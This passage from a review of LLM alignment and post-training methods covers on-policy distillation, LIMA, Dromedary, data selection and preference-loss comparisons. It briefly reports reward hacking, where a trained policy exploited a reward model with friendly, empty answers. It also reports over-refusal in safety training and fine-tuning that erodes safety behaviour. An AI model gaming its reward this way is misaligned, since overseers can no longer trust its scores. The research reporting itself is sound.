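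Most of the remaining compute time goes to generating the student's responses. *Weak-to-Strong On-Policy Distillation* (2026) reports 868 seconds per step for ordinary on-policy distillation, and only 20% more when three frozen models score the text instead of one. Shortening the responses saves much more time than using fewer scoring models. Song and Zheng describe a schedule that starts with short openings of responses and lengthens them during training. It took 53.0 hours on eight A100 GPUs, compared with 148.3 hours for full responses, and accuracy stayed within half a point for Qwen3-8B-Base. For a weaker student, very short openings hurt accuracy on unfamiliar tasks.

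### Instruction following and safety

All of these savings come from maths and science questions with checkable answers. For alignment in the narrower sense, the clearest evidence is for a different use, restoring behaviour that later training has damaged. Thinking Machines Lab trained Qwen3-8B on the lab's internal documents and measured the model's knowledge of them and its score on IF-Eval, a test of following instructions.

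| Model | Knowledge of the documents | IF-Eval |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 18% | 85% |
| Trained on documents only | 43% | 45% |
| Trained on 70% documents, 30% chat data | 36% | 79% |
| The same, then on-policy distillation | 41% | 83% |

The teacher in the last row was the original Qwen3-8B, and the prompts were general chat requests unrelated to the documents. The student recovered nearly all of its old behaviour without losing the new knowledge. SFT can't easily do this. When the lab used SFT to train Qwen3-32B on the model's own responses, which should have changed nothing, its IF-Eval score fell. The lab suggests that each finite batch differs slightly from the model's true distribution and that these small errors accumulate. Results on retaining knowledge are more mixed. In a study of learning facts one after another that Song and Zheng describe, on-policy distillation kept earlier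 facts better than training on fixed teacher text but not as well as SFT on varied examples.

For safety training, several groups in 2026 used the model as its own teacher. The teacher is a copy of the student with an extra instruction in its prompt that the student doesn't see. *PolicyAlign* (2026) uses a written safety policy as the instruction. *Reducing the Safety Tax in LLM Safety Alignment with On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) gives the teacher a prompt that encourages refusal when a request is harmful and one that encourages help when it is harmless, to keep the student from refusing too much. In these methods, people write a short text about how to behave instead of labelling individual responses, and the teacher converts that text into a target for every token.

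Such targets are dense but often poor. According to *EOPSA* (2026), the teacher's corrections fade late in a response if the student has already begun to comply with a harmful request. The extra instruction also changes the teacher's style, so many tokens get a training signal unrelated to safety. *SafeSteer* (2026) limits the loss to safety-related words. Its teacher refused nearly all of 805 harmless requests, yet the student did not refuse too often. *Constitutional On-Policy Safe Distillation* (2026) first calibrates the teacher with SFT. It reports a better balance of safety and helpfulness on 12 benchmarks than plain on-policy distillation or GRPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm without a value model.

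Distillation can also help safety behaviour survive later training. Fine-tuning a model on harmless maths problems often makes it easier to trick into harmful answers. *Can Native Safety Travel?* (2026) reports that a 1.7-billion-parameter student lost less of its resistance to such tricks after fine-tuning if it had first learned on-policy from a teacher whose pretraining included safety. SFT-like distillation on the teacher's own text could leave the student worse off than ordinary safety training. The developers tested their own method in each of these safety studies, and none includes a cost comparison like the one for Qwen3.

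### What the teacher has to provide

The teacher must be able to work from the student's text, which is a stronger requirement than scoring well on its own answers. In work on maths that Song and Zheng cite, a teacher finished the student's solutions less accurately as the student's part got longer. *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* gives two conditions for success that a higher benchmark score does not guarantee: the two models need compatible ways of reasoning, and the teacher must have abilities that the student hasn't already met in training.

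Thinking Machines Lab calls reverse KL "unhackable" because a low divergence always means that the teacher assigns a high probability to the student's behaviour. This is an advantage over a reward model, which RRHF's online version exploited with friendly, empty answers. But reverse KL does not protect against the teacher's own errors. If the teacher gave "Sydney" a probability of 0.95, the student would learn the mistake as efficiently as a correct answer, and no other term in the loss would counteract it.

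The method also needs the teacher's probabilities, which rules out models that provide only text. Both models must also divide text into the same tokens. If one model writes "Canberra" as a single token and the other as "Can" and "berra", their probabilities refer to different events. Researchers have tried matching longer stretches of text instead, but Song and Zheng cite an analysis in which adding such matches to the shared tokens worsened results for all three pairs of models tested.

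### Whether a student can pass its teacher

A student that only imitates its teacher should not surpass it, but some methods avoid this limit. Agarwal and colleagues added a reward for summaries that follow from the article, which made their student more factually consistent than a teacher 12 times its size. *Weak-to-Strong On-Policy Distillation* uses two small models, one stronger than the other, and adds the difference between their predictions to those of the untrained student. Both small models can be weaker than the student because the method only needs the direction of improvement between them. Song and Zheng report that exaggerating such differences can help in maths and code, but exaggerating them too much lowers accuracy and lengthens responses.

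A student can also beat its teacher for reasons that have little to do with the teacher. Song and Zheng describe an experiment by Ding and Zhang in which training on only the least probable fifth of the student's tokens matched ordinary on-policy distillation. When Ding and Zhang replaced the teacher's scores on those tokens with one fixed negative number, the student did about as well. That penalty discourages the student's unlikely choices, which probably makes it more consistent without teaching it anything new.

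If that result holds more widely, part of the gain on maths benchmarks doesn't come from the teacher's judgement of each token. That effect is less likely to explain the instruction-following result, where a model regained specific behaviour it had lost. The same control would be worth running there, and on the safety methods, whose teachers are supposed to supply a policy the student doesn't already follow.

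## LIMA and Dromedary: aligning a model by choosing or writing its examples

On-policy distillation scores each token, whereas data curation keeps the plain SFT loss, and the developer's judgement affects training only through the choice of texts.

As in the toy example, training weights every token of an accepted text equally and does not use the texts left out. *Improving LLM Safety and Helpfulness using SFT and DPO* (2025) lists SFT's lack of a mechanism for ranking responses as a weakness.

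Each text is accepted or rejected as a whole, so any mistakes in an accepted text become training targets too. If the accepted answer were "The capital is Canberra, the country's largest city.", SFT would teach the false claim about size as strongly as the true claim about the capital. Unlike in FIGA, the only protection is to keep such text out of the training data.

### LIMA: a thousand selected examples

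Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *LIMA*, proposed the superficial alignment hypothesis, which holds that a model learns almost all of its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and that alignment only teaches it which style and format to use with people. If that is right, a small set of good examples should be enough to align a model. To test this, they fine-tuned the 65-billion-parameter LLaMA on 1,000 examples, without a reward model or preference data.

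The last column of the table is computed from the published counts and average lengths.

| Source | Examples | Average response, in tokens | Share of response tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites | 400 | about 527 | 31% |
| wikiHow, a site of how-to articles | 200 | 1,811 | 53% |
| Stories from a Reddit writing forum | 150 | 274 | 6% |
| Super-Natural Instructions, an existing dataset | 50 | 92 | 1% |
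| Written by the researchers | 200 | 334 | 10% |

LIMA aims for varied prompts and answers in one consistent style. On Stack Exchange, the researchers sampled across 174 communities, took highly rated questions, and kept the top answer if it had a score of at least 10. They dropped answers that were shorter than 1,200 characters, longer than 4,096, written in the first person, or dependent on other answers. They chose the Reddit stories by hand, because upvotes there often go to jokes. For their own 200 prompts, they wrote answers in a uniform tone, usually acknowledging the question before answering it. Thirteen of these prompts were toxic or malicious, and the answers to them refuse partly or fully.

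SFT weights every token equally, so the wikiHow articles make up about half of what the model trains on, and the answers that the researchers wrote themselves make up a tenth. Perplexity on held-out text, the usual check on SFT, got worse as training went on even though the model's answers got better, so the researchers chose the stopping point by hand, using 50 development prompts.

### How LIMA compared with models trained by RLHF

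Crowd workers compared LIMA's answers with those of other models on 300 prompts. They rated LIMA's answer as equal or better in 65% of comparisons with DaVinci003, an OpenAI model trained with RLHF. The figure was 58% against Google's Bard, 46% against Anthropic's Claude and 43% against GPT-4, all in their April 2023 versions. LIMA also did better than a 65-billion-parameter Alpaca trained on 52,000 examples.

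The RLHF models were built on different pretrained models from LIMA's, so the comparison can't show that 1,000 examples can replace RLHF. That would take an RLHF run on the same LLaMA model. Only the Alpaca comparison holds the pretrained model fixed, and it compares two sets of SFT data. The test prompts may also have favored LIMA, because members of the research team wrote 230 of the 300. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge significant contact between the people who wrote the training prompts and those who wrote the test prompts.

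The researchers examined 50 of LIMA's answers and rated half as excellent and six as failures. The model responded safely to 80% of 30 sensitive prompts, but to only six of the ten with malicious intent. It tended to fail when the intent was implicit, and its thirteen safety-related training examples may be too few to cover such cases.

### Quality, diversity and quantity

The ablations used a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA, with ChatGPT grading the helpfulness of each answer from 1 to 6.

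- Quality: 2,000 filtered Stack Exchange examples scored about 0.5 points higher than 2,000 unfiltered ones.
- Diversity: Stack Exchange examples also beat 2,000 wikiHow examples, whose prompts are all "how to" questions. The two sites differ in other ways too, as Zhou and colleagues point out.
- Quantity: increasing the number of Stack Exchange examples up to 16-fold brought no improvement.

The filter removed short and chatty answers as well as poor ones, and the grading instructions reserved high scores for detailed, well-structured text, so style probably accounts for part of the half-point difference. The quantity result covers only adding examples from a single source, and Zhou and colleagues conclude only that quantity doesn't help unless the prompts become more diverse.

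Adding a few examples to LIMA's training set had large effects when they filled a gap. The original set had no conversations, and the model failed on 15 of 42 turns in 10 test chats. The researchers then added 30 dialogues, ten of their own and twenty edited from Stack Exchange comments. After retraining, the model failed on 1 of 46 turns, and the share of excellent responses rose from 45.2% to 76.1%. The researchers graded these chats themselves. In another test, adding six examples with formatting requirements was enough for the model to write a structured marketing plan, although the training set contained no such plans. Thirty dialogues are hardly enough to teach a model to converse from nothing, so these results are the paper's best evidence that pretraining had already supplied the ability.

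### Dromedary: examples written by the model under written rules

LIMA's developers concede that writing and choosing such examples takes a lot of mental effort and is hard to scale up. Sun, Shen and colleagues (2023), in *Principle-Driven Self-Alignment of Language Models from Scratch with Minimal Human Supervision*, had the pretrained model write the examples instead. Their procedure, Self-Align, turned LLaMA-65B into an assistant called Dromedary in four steps:

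1. Generate prompts. Starting from 175 hand-written tasks, LLaMA writes new ones, and a filter removes duplicates and poor ones. The researchers add 20 types of question that a fixed model can't answer or tends to get wrong, such as questions about future events, and LLaMA invents topics and prompts for each type. The result is 366,718 prompts.
2. Answer them under rules. Sixteen written principles and five worked examples precede every prompt. In the examples, the assistant first notes which principles apply. Asked who is president of the United States in 2025, it notes that its knowledge ends in 2021 and picks the principles on helpfulness, candour and dated knowledge, then answers accordingly. After filtering, 258,878 pairs of prompts and answers remain.
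3. Train on the answers alone. The researchers strip out the principles, worked examples and notes, and run SFT on the original LLaMA. The model now tends to follow the principles without reading them, which saves about 1,800 tokens on every request.
4. Lengthen the answers. The model from step 3 is often too brief, so the researchers prompt it to be thorough, collect 358,777 longer answers, and run SFT on the original LLaMA again with these.

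People wrote 195 prompts, 16 principles and five worked examples for Dromedary, which Sun and colleagues count as fewer than 300 lines. The count leaves out 910 examples, adapted from the Vicuna project, that help the model identify itself correctly.

In Dromedary, the human judgement applies to kinds of behaviour, not particular texts. The loss still treats correct and incorrect answers alike. If LLaMA answered the question about Australia with the toy probabilities, 61% of its answers would be "Sydney", and SFT would train on those too. On average, SFT on a model's own ordinary output doesn't change the model, so any improvement has to come from the principles in the prompt and from the filter. Principles can change when a model refuses, hedges or explains, but they can't supply a fact it lacks.

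The results fit this. HHH Eval asks a model to pick the better of two answers in about 200 pairs, roughly 50 per category.

| Model | Harmless | Helpful | Honest | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-65B | 71% | 83% | 72% | 77% |
| Alpaca-65B | 76% | 85% | 72% | 79% |
| Dromedary after step 3 | 91% | 86% | 74% | 85% |
| Dromedary after step 4 | 91% | 85% | 74% | 83% |
| ChatGPT | 95% | 85% | 80% | 87% |

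The gain in harmlessness amounts to about ten pairs, and the gains in helpfulness and honesty to one or two. On TruthfulQA, 61% of the final model's answers were both true and informative, compared with 53% for LLaMA and 84% for Vicuna, which was trained on users' conversations with ChatGPT. Sun and colleagues also report 69% on the multiple-choice version, higher than GPT-4's score, but they scored each choice separately as true or false and took GPT-4's result from OpenAI, so the two figures may not be comparable.

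Step 4, which made answers longer, raised the share of true and informative answers from 57% to 61% but lowered the overall HHH score, a drawback Sun and colleagues call a "verbose tax". With GPT-4 as judge, Dromedary beat DaVinci003 and Alpaca on 80 open-ended questions and lost to ChatGPT and Vicuna. Sun and colleagues ran no human evaluation, and they saw the model occasionally invent information, which violated its principles.

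Self-Align builds on Self-Instruct, the method behind step 1, in which a model multiplies a small set of hand-written tasks. Alpaca's developers had used a version of it in which DaVinci003 wrote the 52,000 examples, so the examples carried over the results of OpenAI's human feedback. Constitutional AI, from Anthropic, also uses written principles, but applies them after the model has answered. In its supervised phase, the model criticises its answer under one principle, rewrites it, and trains on the rewritten text. Sun and colleagues note that Constitutional AI can use any number of principles, while Self-Align's must all fit into the prompt. However, Constitutional AI starts from a model that has already had RLHF.

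### Copying the style of a stronger model

Synthetic examples often come from a stronger model, as Alpaca's did. For *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) trained models of 1.5 to 13 billion parameters on up to 150 million tokens of ChatGPT's output. Crowd workers rated about 70% of the best model's answers as equal to or better than ChatGPT's, but the models compared much less favorably with ChatGPT on Natural Questions, a test of factual knowledge.

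| Training data | LLaMA-7B | LLaMA-13B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17 | 20 |
| ChatGPT's answers to all kinds of users' requests | 10 | 15 |
| 6,000 ChatGPT-written questions and answers resembling the test | 22 | 27 |

ChatGPT scored 31. Training on broad data made the models worse at facts, while narrow data closed about a third of the gap to ChatGPT for the smaller model and almost two thirds for the larger one. The models learned ChatGPT's style easily. When ChatGPT answered with a list, LLaMA did the same 13% of the time before training and 81% after it, compared with 83% for a second ChatGPT answer to the same prompt. Raters without expertise saw confident, well-organised text and missed the errors.

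Gudibande and colleagues explain this much as Zhou and colleagues would, arguing that a modest amount of fine-tuning draws out what a model knows and adds little to it. Training on facts the model doesn't know may even teach it to guess, because the loss rewards a confident answer whether or not the model has any basis for it. These findings support LIMA's hypothesis but weaken its main evidence, because that evidence also consisted of crowd workers' preferences.

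Copying style can help with alignment in the narrow sense. Gudibande and colleagues found that their models' output became less toxic with more imitation data, because the models also learned from ChatGPT to decline questionable requests. But SFT can remove such behavior, and *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes SFT as a key route for attacks that undo safety training.

### Whether a thousand examples are enough

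Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024), in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on LIMA's 1,000 examples and, separately, on 1,000 school maths problems. The LIMA version solved 14.7% of the GSM8K test and the maths version 46.5%. When GPT-4o compared their answers to the same problems, using the LIMA paper's prompt for judges, it preferred the LIMA version 84.4% of the time and the maths version 0.24%. Evidently, a judge asked which answer is better can favour one that seems helpful over one that is correct.

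They also sorted the models' errors into formatting and reasoning errors. A hundred training examples removed most of the formatting errors, as LIMA's hypothesis predicts, but reasoning errors kept falling as the training set grew to its full 7,500 examples. They conclude that the hypothesis is "at best, an over-simplification".

A defender of the hypothesis can reply that the extra examples only made an existing reasoning ability easier to reach. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) tries to make this testable by measuring the length of the shortest program that gets a given performance from a model. After post-training, much shorter programs could get the same strong performance from SmolLM3 and Olmo3 7B. This supports the reply, but it changes the original claim about style into one about how easily a developer can reach an ability.

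The disagreement matters less if SFT doesn't have to teach reasoning. *Reinforcement Learning Unlearns Corrupted SFT Reasoning* (2026) reports that a little SFT is enough to teach the form of an answer, after which reinforcement learning improves the reasoning. Its experiments used only a 1-billion-parameter model, and its findings apply to tasks with checkable answers.

### Careful selection against random selection

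LIMA prompted a search for automatic ways to pick the best examples from a large pool. *Rethinking Data Selection at Scale* (Xia, Yu and colleagues, 2024) tested six of them on the roughly one million examples in OpenHermes 2.5 and on about 440,000 English conversations from WildChat. Each method selected 10,000 examples. The table gives the average over tests of reasoning, maths, coding, knowledge and instruction following. The random column is this report's average over five draws.

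| Pool and model | Random | Worst method | Best method | Whole pool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenHermes, Qwen2-7B | 58.1 | 54.0 | 59.6 | 59.7 |
| OpenHermes, Llama 3 8B | 53.0 | 47.6 | 53.5 | 57.2 |
| WildChat, Qwen2-7B | 59.2 | 53.8 | 60.5 | 61.7 |
| WildChat, Llama 3 8B | 53.4 | 51.2 | 54.6 | 54.6 |

The best method beat random selection by 0.5 to 1.5 points, and choosing the best method after seeing the results exaggerates that gain. Random draws from one pool differed from each other by up to 2.4 points. Xia and colleagues found no statistically significant gain, but their test pooled scores from benchmarks with very different scales and could easily have missed a gain this small. The evidence that some methods do worse than random selection is clearer. One method, which looks for prompts that make the answer hard to predict, mostly picked very short instructions. Scores that measure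 only quality tend to select many similar examples, while a random draw keeps the variety of the pool.

Simply choosing long texts from clusters of similar examples raised Llama 3's scores to 56.2 and 55.5 on the two pools, but it didn't help Qwen2. LIMA's minimum of 1,200 characters may have worked in a similar way.

Ivison, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Large-Scale Data Selection for Instruction Tuning*, found that a method called RDS+ does beat random selection. It takes a few dozen to a few hundred sample questions from the target task and picks the training examples whose internal representations in a pretrained model are most similar to those of the samples. Models trained on 10,000 examples chosen this way from a pool of 5.8 million averaged 50.5 on seven tests, against 41.1 for a random draw balanced across sources. Several other methods got worse as the pool grew.

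This comparison favours RDS+, because it selected a separate training set for each test using questions like those in the test. When the researchers selected one set of hundreds of thousands to millions of examples for all the tasks, its lead over random selection was about two points on average. RDS+ also beat the human-curated mixture for Tülu 2, an open model. Selection therefore seems to work when the developer knows what the model is for, and much less well when the developer has to rely on a general quality score instead.

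Selection still helps when the pool of examples is small and uneven in quality. *What Makes Good Instruction-Tuning Data?* (2026) reports that models trained on a selected 10% of the data beat models trained on all of it in nearly every evaluation.

### Demonstrations in current post-training

Developers train on far more examples than LIMA used. Xia and colleagues, several of whom work at Alibaba, put Qwen2's SFT set at over 500,000 examples, and Ivison and colleagues say that instruction-tuning sets used in practice range from 300,000 to millions of examples. Many of these examples are synthetic, and Cao and colleagues report that many studies rate model-written data above ordinary annotators' work in several respects.

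Some newer selection methods look for examples that suit the model. *The Best Instruction-Tuning Data are Those That Fit* (2025) takes several candidate answers to each prompt and keeps the one to which the pretrained model assigns the highest probability. FIGA's edits are light for the same reason. The paper uses the full Tülu mixture of 939,000 examples for comparison.

SFT is now usually the first stage of training, as it was for the small Qwen3 models before on-policy distillation. On alignment benchmarks, SFT alone trails preference training. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026), a survey, compiles these results for Llama 3 8B:

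| Method | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | Arena-Hard | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 15.2% | 18.3% | 72.1% |
| DPO | 25.1% | 27.8% | 73.2% |
| PPO | 28.4% | 31.2% | 74.3% |
| SimPO | 31.5% | 34.1% | 73.9% |

The exact figures are not very reliable. A test mentioned earlier, also on Llama 3 8B, gave DPO an Arena-Hard win rate more than ten points higher, so the data and training set-up matter as much as the choice between some of these methods. The ranking of the preference methods above SFT is more believable, since all three beat it by about ten points or more on both chat benchmarks, though by only one or two points on maths. Language models judge both chat benchmarks, and the GSM8K comparison by Raghavendra and colleagues showed that style can strongly affect such judgements, so some of the ten points may reflect style that preference training teaches better than SFT does.

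## Same data with different losses, same loss with different data

Most alignment methods were tested with their own data, starting model and judge, so readers can't tell from the published scores whether the loss or the data produced a gain. FIGA's table compared several kinds of method on one model, but the data suited FIGA. Larger experiments vary either the loss or the data while keeping the other fixed, and a few do both.

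### RRHF, PRO, DPO and PPO on the same pairs

Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*, trained Llama 2 7B on Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless data with four methods, and added iterative DPO, in which the model writes new responses, a reward model ranks them, and DPO trains on the resulting pairs. A reward model not used in training scored the results, and GPT-4 compared each model's answers with the dataset's chosen responses.

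| Method | Reward | Wins | Ties | Losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT starting model | 0.532 | | | |
| RRHF | 0.523 | 28% | 33% | 39% |
| PRO | 0.529 | 37% | 26% | 37% |
| DPO | 0.611 | 55% | 21% | 24% |
| Iterative DPO | 0.678 | 55% | 18% | 27% |
| PPO | 0.718 | 57% | 21% | 22% |

RRHF and PRO ended up slightly worse than the model they started from, although RRHF had roughly matched PPO in its original paper. Xu and colleagues may have trained RRHF on the dataset's pairs alone, as they did with DPO. If so, the poor result fits the best-of-n finding, since Alpaca also got worse when RRHF's developers trained it this way.

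PPO and DPO differ in their training data as well as their loss, because only PPO trains on text that the model writes during training. Iterative DPO partly separates the two effects, because it keeps DPO's loss but changes the training text. It closes 0.067 of the 0.107 gap in reward between DPO and PPO, so over half of PPO's advantage here may come from its training text. The gap also looks smaller when GPT-4 judges the answers than when the reward model scores them. In direct comparisons, GPT-4 rated PPO's answer better than DPO's in 42% of cases and worse in 30%. Against iterative DPO, PPO won 36% of comparisons and lost 28%.

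Xu and colleagues also give a theoretical reason to expect DPO to do worse. They prove that any policy PPO can find with a learned reward model also minimises DPO's loss, but that DPO's loss has other minima. Suppose the only training example is a preference for "Canberra" over "Sydney". DPO's loss then depends only on the ratio of the two answers' probabilities, so it reaches its minimum when "Sydney" has a probability of zero, even if the model answers "Melbourne" 90% of the time. PPO's KL penalty prevents this if the reference model never answers "Melbourne".

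The proof relies on a reference model that gives some responses zero probability, a case that DPO's derivation excludes. However, the effect also appeared in a simulation with eight prompts and eight possible responses, where DPO raised the probability of one response from 0.11 to 0.23 even though it was missing from the data.

### Nine losses with tuned settings

Meng, Xia and Chen (2024), in *SimPO*, compared their loss with eight others. Besides RRHF, SLiC-HF and DPO, these included five more recent methods:

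- IPO replaces DPO's logistic curve with a squared error.
- CPO and ORPO drop the reference model and add an SFT term.
- KTO learns from single responses marked as good or bad.
- R-DPO corrects DPO for differences in length.

In the base set-up, each model went through SFT on open data and then learned from the UltraFeedback pairs. In the instruct set-up, an already instruction-tuned model wrote five responses to each UltraFeedback prompt, and a small reward model picked the best and the worst as a pair. Meng and colleagues tuned every loss and reported its best result. The table gives length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2.

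| Method | Mistral 7B, base | Mistral 7B, instruct | Llama 3 8B, base | Llama 3 8B, instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 8.4% | 17.1% | 6.2% | 26.0% |
| RRHF | 11.6% | 25.3% | 12.1% | 31.3% |
| SLiC-HF | 10.9% | 24.1% | 12.3% | 26.9% |
| CPO | 9.8% | 23.8% | 10.8% | 28.9% |
| ORPO | 14.7% | 24.5% | 12.2% | 28.5% |
| KTO | 13.1% | 24.5% | 14.2% | 33.1% |
| IPO | 11.8% | 20.3% | 14.4% | 35.6% |
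| DPO | 15.1% | 26.8% | 18.2% | 40.3% |
| R-DPO | 17.4% | 27.3% | 17.6% | 41.1% |
| SimPO | 21.5% | 32.1% | 22.0% | 44.7% |

The choice of loss matters on this benchmark. Two losses picked at random differ by about 4 points on average in the first three columns and by 7.6 in the last. DPO or R-DPO is the best of the older methods in every column, and RRHF trails DPO by 1.5 to 9 points.

In an ablation on the base version of Mistral, SimPO without its margin scored 16.8%, 5.2 points above RRHF. Both use the mean log-probability, so the gap must come from their remaining differences, the shape of the ranking loss and RRHF's SFT term. Adding the margin raised SimPO's score by another 4.7 points. When Meng and colleagues kept the margin but removed the length normalisation, the score fell to 11.9% and the model produced long, repetitive text.

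The ranking of methods can depend on the benchmark. On Arena-Hard, which has no correction for length, CPO beat SimPO on the instruct version of Mistral by 22.6% to 21.0%, although it trailed by more than 8 points on AlpacaEval 2. CPO's answers were on average 50% longer than SimPO's. The methods scored about the same on MT-Bench, and Meng and colleagues attribute small differences on it to chance.

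Scores also can't be carried over from one study to another. DPO's Arena-Hard win rate on the base version of Llama 3 is 15.9% here, but 27.8% and 38.5% in the two other sources with a similar set-up. These differences for a single method are larger than most of the differences between methods within each study.

For the same reason, the gaps Nguyen and colleagues measured between token-level losses can't be compared directly with SimPO's lead, because the gaps come from tests of knowledge and reasoning.

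### DPO on fourteen datasets

Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, used DPO to train Tülu 2 13B, a version of Llama 2 that had already gone through SFT, on 14 preference datasets. They evaluated the results on 11 benchmarks covering six skills: factual knowledge, reasoning, coding, truthfulness, safety and instruction following. The table shows some of the datasets.

| Training data | Pairs | Safety | Instruction following | Average of six skills |
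|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (SFT model) | | 91.8 | 44.2 | 56.8 |
| Chatbot Arena 2024, votes by website visitors | 34,269 | 58.1 | 50.7 | 51.5 |
| AlpacaFarm, human labels | 9,686 | 90.7 | 44.5 | 56.2 |
| HelpSteer | 9,270 | 92.5 | 45.2 | 58.0 |
| Helpful and Harmless | 158,530 | 93.1 | 45.4 | 58.1 |
| Nectar | 180,099 | 93.1 | 47.8 | 59.2 |
| UltraFeedback, one overall score | 60,908 | 92.1 | 51.1 | 60.3 |
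| UltraFeedback, average of separate scores | 60,908 | 91.9 | 52.8 | 61.0 |

The average scores for the best and worst datasets are 9.5 points apart. Chatbot Arena's average is low entirely because the model's safety score fell by 33.7 points, while its instruction following improved. Ivison and colleagues suspect that the site's visitors tend to prefer more toxic answers. Dataset size mattered little, since HelpSteer did as well as the Helpful and Harmless data with about a seventeenth of the pairs. The model's factual knowledge score stayed within one point of the starting model's on every dataset, so preference pairs did not teach it new facts.

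The last two rows are the study's cleanest test of labels. Both use prompts from the same dataset, but in one the response with the higher overall score is preferred, and in the other the response with the higher average of separate scores for qualities such as truthfulness and helpfulness. Using separate scores added 0.7 points. These labels are more detailed than usual, but each score still applies to a whole response.

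Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) tested the same idea on newer models in *When Data Is the Algorithm*. They trained eight models with DPO on five public datasets, using the same settings throughout, and averaged their scores on 14 benchmarks. A Llama 3.1 8B model averaged 50.1 before DPO and between 50.2 and 54.0 after it, depending on the dataset. Qwen 2.5 7B averaged 56.6 before and between 57.0 and 59.6 after. These averages can hide trade-offs between skills. A dataset of code pairs raised the Llama model's score on HumanEval, a coding test, from 57.9% to 70.7%, but cut its score on ARC, a set of science questions, from 55.0% to 45.1%.

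Djuhera and colleagues then built a new dataset from the five. In four of them, 20–30% of the pairs had labels that did not match a reward model's ranking. They removed these pairs and those with poor prompts. The first mixture beat the best existing dataset by only 0.2 points on Llama and 0.9 on Qwen. After looking at the results, they added 17,000 maths and code pairs, then 3,000 more on information seeking and reasoning. The final mixture, UltraMix, beat the best existing dataset by 2.1 and 2.5 points respectively.

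These leads are probably too high because they revised the mixture using the same benchmarks they report. UltraMix also beat the best existing dataset on all six other models, by 1.1 to 1.9 points, but this is only a partial check because it used the same 14 benchmarks.

### Cleaning and selecting preference pairs

Changing a whole dataset alters prompts, responses and labels at once. Cleaning changes less, because it removes or relabels pairs in an existing dataset. Yeh and Li (2025), in *Clean First, Align Later*, tested 13 cleaning methods on four datasets. They trained Llama 3 8B with DPO on each cleaned version, then scored the trained models' answers with a separate reward model.

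Cleaning lowered the average reward in 30 of the 52 combinations of method and dataset. The most reliable method scores each pair with six public reward models and removes the pair if more than half of them score the rejected response higher. It raised the average reward on all four datasets.

Removing such pairs works much better than flipping their labels. On PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset about harmful requests, the reward was 6.32 without cleaning, 8.48 after removal and 3.18 after flipping. Yeh and Li examined 50 pairs that the vote had marked as unreliable in another dataset, HelpSteer2. Many had poor prompts, such as a bare greeting or a request for product descriptions without any product data. Neither response to such a prompt is very useful, so swapping the labels doesn't help.

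Qi, Xu and Jin (2025), in *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap*, recommend nearly the opposite. They use an already aligned model and its reference model to compute DPO's implicit reward for both responses in each pair, then keep the pairs with the smallest gap between chosen and rejected. They argue that these pairs teach the model more because DPO gives them more weight. They report that training on 10% of the data beat training on all of it in over 67.5% of cases.

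However, the ranking uses the signed gap, so it starts with pairs where the gap is negative, meaning that the model prefers the rejected response. The gradient is largest on those pairs, but they are also the ones most likely to be mislabelled. One of Yeh and Li's cleaning methods removes exactly this kind of pair. Its effect depended on the dataset:

| Share of pairs with the smallest gap removed | Helpful and Harmless | UltraFeedback |
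|---|---|---|
| None | 6.00 | 4.11 |
| 10% | 6.14 | 3.99 |
| 20% | 5.93 | 3.89 |
| 30% | 6.33 | 3.84 |
| 40% | 6.06 | 3.73 |

On UltraFeedback, the reward fell steadily as more pairs with a small gap were removed, which supports Qi and colleagues. The human-labelled Helpful and Harmless data showed no clear trend. A pair with a small gap may be a difficult but useful comparison in one dataset and a labelling mistake in another. The two groups also used different models to compute the gaps, so they may have picked different pairs.

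### Fewer than 2,000 labelled responses

Yao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Less Data, Better Alignment*, filtered far more strictly. Mistral 7B wrote four answers to each of 13,559 prompts. Three copies of Qwen3-8B scored every answer from 1 to 10, one copy each for helpfulness, factual accuracy and conciseness. A fourth copy could subtract up to 0.15 points for flaws in the reasoning. Answers whose scores varied too much were discarded. Of the rest, an answer counted as good if all three scores were at least 7, and as bad if all three were at most 4. Only 1,871 of the 54,236 answers passed, and Mistral 7B was then trained on them with KTO.

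| Training of Mistral 7B | Examples | MT-Bench | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 7.41 | 52.7% |
| DPO | 10,000 pairs | 7.08 | 54.9% |
| SimPO | 10,000 pairs | 7.23 | 54.0% |
| ORPO | 10,000 pairs | 7.42 | 54.3% |
| KTO | 20,000 responses | 7.25 | 54.0% |
| KTO, random sample | 1,871 responses | 7.10 | 52.8% |
| KTO, best by helpfulness score | 1,871 responses | 7.18 | 53.2% |
| KTO, agreement filter | 1,871 responses | 7.50 | 57.3% |

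The scores average four runs with different seeds, and the standard deviations on MT-Bench are between 0.05 and 0.11. The agreement filter scored 0.40 points higher than a random sample of the same size, a difference well above those deviations. But it scored only 0.09 higher than the untrained model, and it lowered the model's MT-Bench maths score from 6.45 to 5.70. Yao and colleagues suggest that the conciseness score may penalise long derivations. On Llama 3.1 8B, the same filter didn't improve the MT-Bench score.

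GPT-4o and Claude Opus 4.7, which were not used for the filtering, both preferred the filtered model's answers. For example, in 129 comparisons with a model trained with SimPO, GPT-4o preferred the filtered model 50% of the time and the SimPO model 27%. The two models differ in both training data and loss, so either or both could explain the result.

### Whether the data matters more than the loss

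Ivison and colleagues rank preference data first in importance, followed by the algorithm, the reward model and the prompts used in PPO training. The range from best to worst option is a poor test of this ranking because it tends to grow with the number of options, and they compared 14 datasets but only two algorithms. The average gap between two options is a fairer measure. They trained with both DPO and PPO on five datasets, so this average can be calculated for datasets and for algorithms on the same models and benchmarks. The other two studies that varied both data and algorithm allow a similar calculation.

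| Model and measure | Average gap between losses | Effect of changing the data |
|---|---|---|
| Tülu 2 13B, average of six skills | 0.7 | 2.8 |
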